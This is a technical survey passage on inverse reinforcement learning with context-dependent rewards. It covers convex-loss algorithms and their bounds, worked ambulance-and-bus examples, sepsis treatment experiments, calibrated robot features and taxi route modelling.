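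*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea of a hidden goal by letting the hidden variable determine the starting states and transitions as well as the reward. Both this approach and methods that encode demonstrations infer the goal in context, as language models do, by taking the demonstration as input without changing the weights. In 2018, Xu and colleagues tried two networks of this kind as baselines, and both overfitted badly when they had to infer rewards from images. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) still cites the early methods of Xu, Yu, Ghasemipour and their respective colleagues.

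### Goals outside the training distribution

All four approaches assume that the new goal resembles the training goals, and in most of the experiments it did. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested speeds halfway between the training speeds, so every test speed was within 0.05 of one the policy was trained on. A policy that always ran at the nearest training speed would have had an error of 0.05, lower than any they measured. The experiment shows that the policy uses the demonstrations, but not that it can infer a new speed.

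Xu and colleagues went further by testing objects that had not appeared in training, and their method still did best. But the agent still had to reach one object, avoid two and prefer dirt. Their results in new houses are weaker evidence, since even behavioural cloning did better there than in the known houses, which suggests that the tasks were easier. Neither experiment changed the rules, for example by including an agent that prefers grass.

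The approaches also differ in what more demonstrations can achieve. Suppose that the training drivers on the motorway have values of $b$ between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, and that the new driver has $b=3$ and stays behind the lorry in heavy traffic every time. With Gleave and Habryka's penalty at $\kappa=4$, softmax choices at $\lambda=1$ and the average held at 1, the estimate of $b$ is 1.6 after one drive, 1.9 after two and 2.05 after three. The learner wrongly overtakes until the third drive, when the evidence outweighs the prior and the estimate passes 2, the value at which overtaking and staying behind are equally good. A method with a hidden goal may never learn to prefer staying behind. If its reward network has learned to turn every $m$ into a $b$ between 0 and 2, its estimate cannot exceed 2, however many drives it sees.

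Such a method also gives no warning, because $q$ returns some $m$ for any trajectory. The learner could check how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations. The probability of five drives in a row behind the lorry is about 3% if $b=2$ and 78% if $b=3$. But Yu and colleagues use only a single demonstration, for which the probabilities are 50% and 95%, so the check could not reject either value.

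## Learning how the reward depends on an observed context

A learner may not need a demonstration of a new task if the goal depends on something it can see, such as whether a vehicle is an ambulance or a bus. Belogolovsky and colleagues developed algorithms that use demonstrations from other contexts to learn how the reward depends on the context.

In the linear model, the reward is $R_c(s)=c^TW\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the feature vector of state $s$ and the context $c$ is a vector of $d$ nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Each row of $W$ therefore contains the reward weights for a context with a single nonzero entry, and the weights for any other context are a weighted average of the rows. The transition probabilities may be averaged in the same way, from $d$ base environments that the learner knows.

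Suppose that the pure contexts are "ambulance" and "bus", and let $p$ be the weight on "ambulance". A minibus that takes patients to hospital appointments might have $p=0.5$. Every vehicle can drive fast, with feature expectations (speed, safety) of (8, 2), or carefully, with (3, 9). The true rows of $W$ give these values:

| Context | True weights | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | (1, 0.2) | 8.4 | 4.8 |
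| Bus | (0.2, 1) | 3.6 | 9.6 |

At ambulance weight $p$, driving fast is worth $3.6+4.8p$ and driving carefully is worth $9.6-4.8p$, so the best policy switches from careful to fast as $p$ rises past $0.625$.

The reward changes smoothly with $p$, but the best policy changes abruptly. Belogolovsky and colleagues argue that this makes the reward easier to learn than a cloned policy that takes the context as an input, because cloning requires learning every abrupt change from examples. Abbeel and Ng's method returns policies for the demonstrated task but no rule for other tasks. Hallak and colleagues object to making the context part of the state. Doing so would also limit the learner to a finite number of contexts and enlarge the state space in proportion to that number.

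### A convex loss

To learn $W$, the algorithms minimise

$$L(W)=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_\pi\ c^TW\big(\mu_c(\pi)-\mu_c^E\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_c^E$ contains the demonstrator's feature expectations in context $c$. The expression in brackets is the value that the demonstrator appears to give up if the learned reward is correct. It is never negative, because the maximum includes the demonstrator's own policy. If it is zero, the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the learned reward.

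The loss is Ratliff and colleagues' maximum-margin objective with $c^TW$ in place of a single weight vector, and without the margin or the penalty on large weights. Researchers in inverse optimisation call it the suboptimality loss. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of that field, describes it as popular and often tractable, but without statistical guarantees.

For a fixed policy and context, the expression is linear in $W$. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, so $L$ has no local minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. It does have kinks, at matrices where the best policy changes, and there it has no gradient. A subgradient is enough to find the minimum, however. Let $\hat\mu_c$ be the feature expectations of the best policy under the current $W$. Then

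$$g(W)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[c\,(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E)^T\big]$$

is a subgradient. To see why, evaluate the loss at any other matrix $Z$. The policy that was best for $W$ is still available, so the maximum is at least as large as what this policy gives:

$$L(Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_c\big[c^TZ(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E)\big]\ =\ L(W)+\langle Z-W,\,g(W)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets multiply the matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The tangent plane defined by $g$ thus never lies above the loss.

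To compute $g$, the learner plans once in each context and subtracts. It does not have to work out how the optimal policy changes with the reward, as Xu and colleagues' meta-learning method does. A step against $g$ raises the weights on features that the demonstrator collects more of than the learner does. Each row changes in proportion to its share of the context.

### One demonstration at a time

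Let both learned rows start at (0.5, 0.5). Driving fast then appears to be worth 5 and driving carefully 6 in every context, so the learner always drives carefully. The first demonstration shows an ambulance driving fast. The difference $\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E$ is $(3,9)-(8,2)=(-5,7)$, and it applies only to the ambulance row. With a step size of 0.05, this row becomes

$$(0.5,\,0.5)-0.05\,(-5,\,7)=(0.75,\,0.15).$$

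Driving fast is now worth 6.3 in an ambulance and driving carefully 3.6, so the learner handles both pure contexts correctly. It does badly in the contexts between them, because it switches to fast driving at $p=0.27$ instead of 0.625. If all values of $p$ are equally common, the average value gap has fallen only from 0.68 to 0.60.

More demonstrations of ambulances and buses would change nothing, since the learner already matches them. A demonstration at $p=0.5$ helps because the driver is careful there while the learner would drive fast. The difference is now $(5,-7)$, and each row receives half of the correction. The rows become (0.625, 0.325) and (0.375, 0.675), the switch moves to 0.77, and the average value gap falls to 0.10.

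The learner is now too cautious between 0.625 and 0.77. With the same step size, another demonstration at $p=0.7$ would overcorrect, moving the switch back to 0.34. A step a quarter as large would move it to 0.63. This is why the algorithms shrink their steps over time. Useful demonstrations also become rarer as the errors shrink. Only a context between 0.625 and 0.77 would now cause another correction, and a randomly drawn context falls in that range about one time in seven.

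Even unlimited demonstrations in every context would not reveal the four true weights. They would show that the switch is at 0.625, but many matrices share that switch point. Any of these matrices is good enough for new contexts in the same environment.

### Four algorithms

Projected subgradient descent is the method of the example with two additions. The step size falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, and after each step the learner moves $W$ back to the nearest matrix of length at most 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The algorithm returns the average of all its matrices. After $T$ contexts, the loss of this average is at most of order

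$$\frac{\sqrt{dk}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}.$$

Exponential weights keeps all entries of $W$ nonnegative, with a sum of 1. It multiplies each entry by $\exp(-\alpha_t g_{ij})$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and rescales the matrix, rather than subtracting $\alpha_t g$. Its bound has $\sqrt{\log(dk)}$ in place of $\sqrt{dk}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 after about 110,000 contexts if $W$ has four entries, and after about 480,000 if it has 400. Under the bound for projected subgradient descent, a hundred times as many entries require a hundred times as many contexts. Because the entries are nonnegative, exponential weights cannot represent a dislike directly, so the designer has to replace a feature such as "collision" with its opposite, "no collision".

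Evolution strategies don't need the formula for $g$. The algorithm makes many small random changes to $W$, calculates the loss for each, and combines the changes into an estimate of the slope. Each change requires planning again, so a single step can take hundreds of plans. The theorem's bound on the number of steps needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ is of order $(dk)^3/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. Belogolovsky and colleagues' summary lists only the square of $dk$, which leaves out how the loss's slope depends on $dk$. They include the method because it often does better in practice than its bound suggests and because it works when a neural network replaces the matrix $W$.

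All three methods need only one demonstration drive in each training context. The demonstrator's feature expectations enter the subgradient linearly, so random variation between drives averages out over many updates. One way to keep recordings finite is to end the drive after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. A drive then reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the undiscounted sum of its features equals the discounted sum on average. Another is to cut every drive at a fixed length, which adds a small error. At $\gamma=0.9$, 47 steps keep this error to about 0.01 in the terms of the paper's bound.

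The ellipsoid method is different because it relies on a human who supervises the learner. It is Amin and colleagues' algorithm with the $dk$ entries of $W$ as the unknowns. The same volume argument limits the number of rounds with a value gap above $\varepsilon$ to

$$2dk(dk+1)\ln\frac{4k\sqrt{dk}}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

For the ambulance and the bus, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this comes to 203 rounds. Again, the contexts can arrive in any order.

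If the human demonstrates only single drives, each cut again requires a batch of corrections. For this small example, the theorem requires about 1.9 million corrections per batch at 95% confidence. The theorem also holds if the demonstrator's weights vary a little from day to day or from one doctor to another, but in this example no weight may be off by more than about 0.006.

| Method | What the demonstrator supplies | What the theorem limits | Contexts or rounds needed, apart from constants |
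|---|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | One drive in every context | Average loss | $dk/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Exponential weights | One drive in every context | Average loss | $\log(dk)/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Evolution strategies | One drive in every context | Average loss | $(dk)^3/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Ellipsoid | A verdict on each policy, feature expectations after a mistake | Rounds with a value gap above $\varepsilon$ | $d^2k^2\log(dk/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon))$ |
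| Ellipsoid with batches | A verdict on each action, a drive after a bad one | Rounds with an action more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best | $d^2k^4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, times a logarithm |

### Why a small loss is not enough

The theorems for the first three methods guarantee a small loss, but a learner can have zero loss without having learned anything. If $W=0$, every policy is worth zero, so the demonstrator's policy is as good as any other and $L(W)=0$. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) point out this problem with the suboptimality loss in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*. They contrast this loss with the "estimate loss", which is the value gap, since it measures how much the learner's choice loses under the true weights. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) also sums the two losses separately.

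Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under any $W$ with zero loss. But the learner has to choose among all the policies optimal under $W$, and may choose one that the demonstrator would reject.

An obvious remedy is to forbid $W=0$. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) adds a linear constraint to rule out trivial solutions, and exponential weights has a similar effect because it makes the entries sum to 1. Belogolovsky and colleagues' formula for projected subgradient descent also avoids zero, because it rescales every matrix to a length of exactly 1. But their theorem assumes a projection onto all matrices of length at most 1, a set that includes zero. The theorem doesn't cover the rescaled version, because the matrices of length exactly 1 do not form a convex set.

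Even if the zero matrix is excluded, some matrices make the policies tie. If both rows are proportional to (0.7, 0.5), driving fast and driving carefully have the same value in every context, and the loss is zero. A learner that breaks ties in favour of careful driving loses 3.6 for every ambulance. With one feature per state, equal weights give every state the same reward. The exponential weights algorithm usually starts from equal weights, so in that case its loss is zero before the first demonstration.

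Requiring a strict preference doesn't help either. With both rows at (0.69, 0.51), careful driving appears better by 0.12 in every context. The loss for an ambulance is only 0.12, but the value gap is still 3.6. Moving the rows closer to a tie can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing the value gap.

Ratliff and colleagues' margin was meant to prevent this. If the demonstrated policy must beat the other one by 1, a tie has a loss of 1 and a wrong choice has a loss of at least 1. The fraction of contexts in which the learner is wrong is therefore at most the average loss. But near $p=0.625$ the two policies are almost equally good, so no matrix of bounded norm can give the right one a margin of 1 there, and even the true $W$ has a positive loss.

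### Bounds on the value gap

The ellipsoid theorem does not have this problem, because it counts rounds with a true value gap. The algorithm even starts at $W=0$, where it picks an arbitrary policy, and the human objects if that policy is bad. But this requires a supervisor, whereas the other three methods can learn from recordings.

There is also a way to get a guarantee about the value gap from the subgradient method itself. In each context, the loss and the value gap add up to a simple expression:

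$$\underbrace{c^TW_t(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E)}_{\text{loss}}+\underbrace{c^TW^*(\mu_c^E-\hat\mu_c)}_{\text{value gap}}=c^T(W_t-W^*)(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E),$$

where $W^*$ is the true matrix. For the ambulance in the first demonstration, the loss was 1 and the value gap 3.6, and the right-hand side is 4.6. The standard proof for subgradient descent limits the sum of the right-hand sides over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt T$. The proof that the loss is small then simply drops the value gap, which cannot be negative. Sakaue and colleagues keep both terms, following work by Bärmann and colleagues from 2017. The average value gap thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ too, as long as a suitably scaled $W^*$ is among the allowed matrices.

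The matrix $W=0$ is no longer an exception. If a tie leads the learner to the wrong policy, the value gap counts against it, and the next update breaks the tie.

This guarantee applies to a learner that acts on its current matrix in each round. If the contexts come from a fixed distribution, it also applies, on average, to a learner that stops and picks one of its past matrices at random. It doesn't apply to the averaged matrix that Belogolovsky and colleagues' algorithm returns. Suppose that nine of ten matrices correctly give fast driving a score 0.1 higher than careful driving, and the tenth gives careful driving a score 1 higher. The averaged matrix then wrongly gives careful driving a score 0.01 higher.

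Sakaue and colleagues show that the total no longer grows with $T$ if the demonstrator's choices are clear-cut. Their bound is of order $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the best option beats the others. Ambulances and buses alone would satisfy this condition, with differences of 3.6 and 6. It fails if $p$ can take any value, because the difference shrinks to zero near the switch.

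The 2026 bounds for a single unknown purpose need no such margin and extend to contexts. Each policy becomes an option whose features are the $dk$ products of a context entry and a feature expectation, and the entries of $W$ are the weights. Gupta and colleagues' method then limits the total value gap to the order of $\sqrt{dk}$, however many contexts arrive. In Sakaue's terms, it is a proper learner, which means it estimates the weights before it sees the options and then takes the best option under that estimate. Sakaue's own method and Dewasurendra's are improper. They can choose a policy in a new context but don't provide a single $W$ that someone could inspect or use elsewhere.

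Random contexts allow another kind of guarantee. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that acts on the incentre, a point deep inside the set of weights consistent with every demonstration so far. This avoids ties, which lie on the edge of the set. With $n$ unknown weights, the expected value gap in the $t$-th context is at most $n/t$ times the largest possible gap. In the ambulance example, where $n=4$, the bound falls to 1% of the largest possible gap by the 400th context. Cutting the guaranteed gap tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many under a $1/\sqrt T$ bound. But every demonstration must be exactly optimal, since a single error could leave no consistent weights.

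The convex loss can still work when demonstrators make errors, as real ones do. Suppose a demonstrator gives up a total value of $D$ over $T$ tasks. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* proves a regret bound of order $n\ln T+\sqrt{Dn\ln T}$. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses the same loss and compares the learner with the demonstrator's actual choices. The learner falls short of those choices by an amount that depends on $\sqrt D$, so its total value gap is $D$ plus this amount. A doctor's small mistakes therefore don't ruin the estimate, but no bound of this kind guarantees that the learner will outperform the doctor.

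### Reusing old policies in new contexts

Even after learning $W$, the learner has to plan in every new context, which can take too long when a patient is waiting. Belogolovsky and colleagues therefore ask how well policies from earlier contexts perform in a new one.

If the transition probabilities are the same in every context, the learner can use generalised policy improvement, a method from Barreto and colleagues. Suppose it has stored the optimal policies $\pi_j$ for contexts $c_j$, along with the feature expectations for each action in each state. Multiplying these by the new weights $c^TW$ gives the value of each action in the new context if the learner follows $\pi_j$ afterwards. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy and can be better than all of them, for instance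 by driving like an ambulance on an empty road and like a bus near a school.

Let $\phi_{\max}$ be the largest sum of absolute values in $W\phi(s)$ over all states. Compared with the optimal policy for the new context, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\|c-c_j\|_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference in any entry of the context. When the context moves from $c_j$ to $c$, the reward of each state changes by at most $\phi_{\max}\|c-c_j\|_\infty$, and the value of any policy by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much. The factor of 2 arises because the old policy may become worse by this amount while the best alternative becomes better by it.

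For the ambulance and the bus, with features between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 48 times the distance. A minibus at $p=0.5$ is 0.5 away from both pure contexts, so the bound is 24. This is uninformative because the two policies never differ by more than 6, though the method does pick careful driving here, which is optimal. To guarantee a loss below 1, the learner needs a stored context within about 0.02. With two pure contexts, that takes about two dozen stored policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pure contexts.

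If the transitions depend on the context too, the stored feature expectations are no longer valid. The learner can still use the policy of a nearby context unchanged, and the loss is then at most

$$\frac{2(\phi_{\max}+\gamma dV_{\max})}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\|c-c_j\|_\infty,$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest optimal value in any context and state. The extra term allows for errors in predicting where actions lead, which add up over the episode. With $V_{\max}=9.6$, the factor of 48 becomes 437.

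Belogolovsky and colleagues state both theorems for the true $W^*$ and note that they hold for any $W$. With a learned $W$, however, the theorems concern value under the learned reward, so they bound only the loss from not planning again. Any loss due to a wrong reward is additional. For example, if $W=0$, then $\phi_{\max}=0$ and the first bound guarantees perfect transfer under the learned reward. Belogolovsky and colleagues also suggest using the old policies only as a starting point for planning, which saves time without relying on the bounds.

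### Linear rules, known environments and complete contexts

The convexity proof requires $c^TW$ to be linear in $W$, but not in the context. If a patient's risk rises steeply with age, the designer can add the square of the age to the context variables. The proof still holds, though $W$ gets another row and the learner needs more data. Belogolovsky and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to rules that are convex in their parameters. Convexity alone does not seem to be enough, because the rule is multiplied by differences in feature expectations, which can be negative, and a convex function times a negative number is concave.

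When $f_W(c)$ is a neural network, the learner can multiply the same difference, $\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^E$, by the network's derivatives and take a step as before. The loss is then no longer convex, and none of the bounds apply.

All these methods also assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities in every context. Belogolovsky and colleagues treat learning them as a separate problem to solve first, as most earlier work on apprenticeship learning does. Errors in this first stage can distort the learned reward. Suppose fast driving is safer than the learner's model predicts, so that an ambulance driver records (8, 5) instead of the predicted (8, 2). The driver now seems to do better than any policy possible in the model, and the loss can be negative. Among weights of length 1, the loss is lowest at about (0.81, 0.58), where it is $-1.7$. Under these weights the model's two policies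 tie, so the best-fitting reward doesn't favor fast driving over careful driving, even though the driver clearly chose to drive fast.

A missing context variable has a similar effect. Suppose the learner cannot see whether a vehicle is an ambulance or a bus, and 90% of the recordings show ambulances. Any reward that prefers fast driving has a positive loss because of the buses, and any reward that prefers careful driving has a positive loss because of the ambulances. Only a reward that rates both equally has zero loss, whatever the proportions. Yet a learner that had to use one policy for all vehicles should drive fast, because the average cost would be 0.6, compared with 3.2 for driving carefully.

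Missing features can also make a demonstrator look irrational. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) explains this geometrically. An optimal policy's feature expectations lie on the boundary of the achievable set. A learner that sees only some of the features sees a projection of this set, much like the shadow of a solid object, and most points on the object's surface fall inside the shadow's outline. An optimal policy whose feature expectations fall inside the projection looks suboptimal under every non-constant reward the learner can express.

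When a hidden context changes the transitions, the learner can even get the order of the rewards wrong. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* gives an example in which the demonstrator prefers state $s_1$ to state $s_2$.

In one hidden context the demonstrator goes to $s_1$, and in the other to $s_2$ because it leads to a valuable third state. If the second context is more common, a learner that ignores the context and treats frequently visited states as rewarding will conclude that $s_2$ is better than $s_1$. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses this by inferring from each trajectory which context the demonstrator was probably in, and interpreting the choice accordingly.

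Work on zero-shot transfer often excludes such cases by assumption. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), which studies learners that do receive a reward, requires the context to be fully observable and fixed during an episode. Medical records are unlikely to make the context fully observable to the learner, because they may omit things the doctor saw when treating the patient.

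## What experiments with context-dependent rewards have shown

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested their algorithms on two small simulated problems, a simulator of hospital treatment, and real patient records. In the simulations they chose the true reward, so they could measure how much value the learner lost in new contexts. Nobody knows the true reward behind the patient records, so there they could only measure how often the learner picked the same treatment as the clinician.

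### Simulations with a known reward

The first experiment compared the running times of projected subgradient descent and Abbeel and Ng's method with the context added to the state. The task was a grid of 12 cells, with a context that determines how much the agent values each cell. Iterations of Abbeel and Ng's method took longer as the number of contexts grew, while those of the subgradient method did not. This is partly because a subgradient step plans for one context, while an iteration of the other method plans for all of them. The subgradient method also achieved a higher value at every training set size, but Abbeel and Ng's method matched more of the demonstrator's actions once it had converged.

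In the driving simulator, a car on a three-lane highway chooses one of three speeds at the start and then only steers. The reward depends on its speed, on avoiding collisions and on staying on the road, and the context sets the priorities among them. All the methods came close to the demonstrator's value in 80 new contexts. The ellipsoid method needed more demonstrations than the subgradient method or evolution strategies, although its bound is better for small errors. It used each demonstration for a single cut, while the other methods repeatedly reused all earlier demonstrations.

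In a separate comparison with one update per context, exponential weights learned fastest, as expected from its bound. However, the true matrix in this test was in the restricted set that exponential weights searches. Replacing the demonstrator's feature expectations with single 40-step drives made little difference to any method.

The learned policies often achieved nearly the same value as the demonstrator's while choosing different actions. This can happen because the car chooses one of three speeds in the starting state and then keeps it. The simulator has 1,530 other states, 510 for each speed. Once the car has chosen, it can never reach 1,020 of them, so the actions a policy assigns there don't affect its value. A policy that differs from the demonstrator's only in the starting state agrees with it in more than 99.9% of states, but drives at the wrong speed the whole way.

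The third experiment simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Belogolovsky and colleagues built the simulator from 5,366 patient records in MIMIC-III, an intensive care database. They used eight fixed characteristics of the patient as the context and grouped 41 changing measurements into states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that maintain blood pressure. To get a realistic reward, they ran the ellipsoid algorithm on the recorded treatments and treated the resulting matrix as the true one. They then computed the optimal policy for each patient and used it as the demonstrator. The simulated doctors were therefore optimal and followed a linear rule, as the theory assumes.

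The subgradient method achieved nearly the full value on 300 new patients. Learning from single 40-step trajectories instead of feature expectations reduced the value by less than 0.5%. With enough training contexts, reusing stored policies worked about as well as planning again for each patient, much better than expected from the bounds on reuse.

Behavioural cloning matched the simulated doctors almost perfectly on the training patients but did poorly on new ones until it had far more data. The comparison somewhat favours the reward learner because it planned with the simulator's true transition probabilities, while the cloned policy received only a compressed description of them.

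The results were similar when the reward was not linear in the context and a neural network had to learn it. In this test, the reward weights switched from one fixed set to another at a certain patient age. A linear rule can't represent such a jump, but the network had to learn only two kinds of patient and had up to 4,000 training examples.

### Agreement with clinicians

For the last experiment, Belogolovsky and colleagues used 14,591 real patient records, each covering at least 40 hours in four-hour steps. They trained on 60% of the patients, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. The context consisted of seven variables: gender, age, weight, a coma score, a score for other illnesses, whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start, and whether this was a readmission. Five measurements of blood pressure, shock and fluids that changed over time defined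 5,000 states. The learner chose among five vasopressor dose levels.

The learner also needed to know how patients respond to treatment. The researchers divided the patients into five groups by context and estimated separate transition probabilities for each group, which gives 125,000 combinations of group, state and dose. Even if every training patient had 20 recorded steps, the data would contain only about 175,000 transitions to cover all these combinations.

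The table shows how often each method chose the clinician's dose for the test patients, with the variation over five runs.

| Method | Receives the context | Infers a reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a neural network | Yes | Yes | 83.74 ± 1.02% |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | 73.12 ± 0.82% |
| Linear reward | Yes | Yes | 45.17 ± 7.14% |

The linear reward, the case the theory covers, did worst by a wide margin. One possible explanation is that clinicians' priorities do not depend linearly on these variables. Another is that the linear rule lacks a constant term. In the theory, the entries of the context add up to 1, so a matrix with identical rows gives every patient the same reward. This no longer works if the variables are centred at zero, as is common in machine learning. A patient whose values are all the opposite of another's would then get the opposite reward,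 whatever the matrix. Adding a constant as an eighth variable would show how much this matters.

Belogolovsky and colleagues say their results suggest that "physicians indeed use personalized treatments based on context". The obvious test is to remove the context, for instance by giving the same neural network identical values for every patient, and see whether agreement with the physicians falls, but they don't report one. All three methods in the table received the context, so the differences between them can't show whether the context helped.

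Their argument relies instead on a comparison with two methods from a 2019 paper by Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, which reached 80 ± 2% and 79 ± 5% on similar but not identical data. The lead over the better method is 3.74 percentage points, less than twice the combined uncertainty if the ± figures are standard deviations. Any real difference could also come from the state space, the transition model or the network. The reward network has about 350 million weights, compared with about 3 million for the cloned policy.

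The share of steps in which clinicians gave the most common dose is also missing. If they gave no vasopressor in 80% of the steps, for example, a rule that never gave any would agree with them 80% of the time. Without this figure, readers can't tell how much of the 83.74% agreement required any knowledge of the patient.

The form of the reward raises another doubt. It has a term for each of the 5,000 states and one for each of the five doses, so the network can reward whatever dose similar patients usually received, which is close to copying the clinicians' habits. Such a reward could predict doses well in the same hospital records without representing what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

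If removing the context did reduce agreement, clinicians might still have the same goals for every patient. A coma score and ventilator use indicate how ill someone is, and the five changing measurements may miss part of this. A doctor who wants the same blood pressure for everyone will still give different doses to patients who respond differently. The context would then improve the predictions even though the reward was the same for all patients.

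### Why agreement is not evidence of good treatment

The simulated doctors were designed to be optimal, so a learner that copied their every action would also have been optimal. Real clinicians make mistakes, and a method that reproduces a harmful habit scores higher than one that corrects it. Belogolovsky and colleagues noticed that clinicians' responses to some measurements looked random and, after consulting clinicians, left those measurements out of the states.

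The agreement rate also counts all differences equally. Over 20 four-hour steps, a rate of 83.74% leaves about three doses that differ from the clinician's. Each might be one level too high, or the learner might withhold the drug when the patient needs it most. The records don't show what would have happened under the learner's dose. At every step, the test returns to the state that the clinician's treatment produced, so it doesn't show where the learner's own decisions would lead over several days.

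The simulator's features included whether the patient was alive 90 days after leaving hospital, but the record study's features did not. Belogolovsky and colleagues have a reason not to rely on survival alone, since it is known only at the end and may not capture everything doctors aim for. But without some measure of outcomes, the study can show how predictable the doses were but not whether they helped.

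### Robot rewards that adapt to a hot stove

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, make a narrower assumption about what the context can change. A person who values safety over speed has the same priorities whether the stove is on or off, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when it is hot. They therefore write the reward as

$$R(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i'(\phi_i(s),s),$$

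where the weights $w_i$ represent the person's priorities and each "calibrated feature" $\phi_i'$ adjusts an ordinary feature to the circumstances. The context is part of the state here, and the learner has to find out which parts of the state matter. Once the robot has learned how heat affects the importance of distance, it can use the same calibrated feature for someone with different priorities.

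The learner uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. For each feature, it shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot respects that feature better. For instance, a full cup close to a laptop is worse than an empty cup in the same place. It then learns the features' weights by asking which of two situations the person prefers overall. The researchers say demonstrations could replace these overall comparisons.

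The experiments used a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The state had 23 numbers, two of them contextual, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. Simulated people answered the questions, and the learner had to infer ten new sets of weights in each environment. The comparison was with a neural network that learned shared features from up to 50 training rewards. With five to ten questions about a new reward, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the network. They matched its accuracy with a tenth as many questions.

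The advantage was largest when only one feature depended on the context. In that experiment, the feature was specified in advance and the method used all 100 training questions on it, while the alternative with 50 rewards had two questions per reward. When all three features depended on the context and each method had 300 training questions, calibrated features still did best, but by a smaller margin.

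The method failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute such failures to random sampling that misses important parts of the space. Here the sampling was bound to miss the stove-off case, because the training data drew the heat at random from all values between 0 and 1, and the probability of drawing exactly 0 was zero. Right next to the stove, the true calibrated feature jumps from 1 when the stove is off to 0 at the slightest heat, so examples with the stove on gave no information about its value with the stove off. The same problem arises with the driver who becomes cautious as soon as it rains.

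Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences about a utensil's distance from a person and from the stove. This time the contexts took a few fixed values, and the problem with irrelevant features did not appear. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones after only 25 questions. The ratings rose up to 50 questions and then levelled off.

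Their answers also suggest that one rule may not fit everyone. Six of the twelve participants wanted broadly the same relation between sharpness and distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. The sepsis study fitted a single rule to many clinicians, and that rule may describe none of them well if they vary as much as these participants did.

### Taxi routes and simulated drivers

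Route choice offers plenty of data on real behaviour, and the destination is an obvious context. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, studied 24,470 taxi trips in part of Shanghai, with 712 road links and 664 destinations. They adapted Fu and colleagues' adversarial method by giving the context to the policy, the reward and the shaping term. Without the destination as context, the learned policies produced routes that wandered for a long time or went in circles.

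Standard route models plan towards a destination, but usually assume that a given road has the same cost wherever the driver is going. Zhao and Liang let the reward itself change, because a driver may choose differently near the end of a trip. At each junction, their networks receive the distance, the number of turns and the types of road on the shortest remaining path, rather than a label for the destination.

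Whether trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips, their method predicted routes better than three standard models and behavioural cloning, and slightly better than an adversarial method that learns only a policy. It still predicted best when the test destinations were absent from the training data. On these new destinations, cloning did much worse than the other methods with 100 or 1,000 trips, but caught up at 10,000. The sepsis simulator showed the same pattern, which suggests that inferring a reward helps most when demonstrations are scarce.

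The better predictions do not establish that drivers' preferences depend on the destination. The recursive logit, a standard model, fixes the reward of each road, but it also differs from the new method in having a linear reward and receiving fewer features. A fair test would compare the same neural network with and without a reward that varies by destination, giving the planner the destination in both cases. Training the new method on 10,000 trips took about five hours, compared with four minutes for the recursive logit. Once trained, it generated routes in 1.5 seconds, while the models that compare whole paths needed more than 20 minutes.

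People heading for the same place also choose different roads. In the Shanghai data, 59 trips between the same start and destination followed 12 different routes. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) therefore infers a distribution of preferences for each context instead of a single reward. In its simulated road networks, a road's features determine the average and spread of drivers' preferences for it, and each driver takes the route they most prefer overall. The learner receives only the share of drivers who use each road.

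The researchers used the inferred distributions to match drivers with passengers, and measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual expected cost of the matches. Averaged over new contexts, this error was 1.6 to 25 times smaller than for the leading alternatives. Because the error is squared, a factor of 25 corresponds to roughly a factor of five in the unsquared error. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods they compared, recovered only the distributions' location, which determines how costly a road typically seems to drivers.

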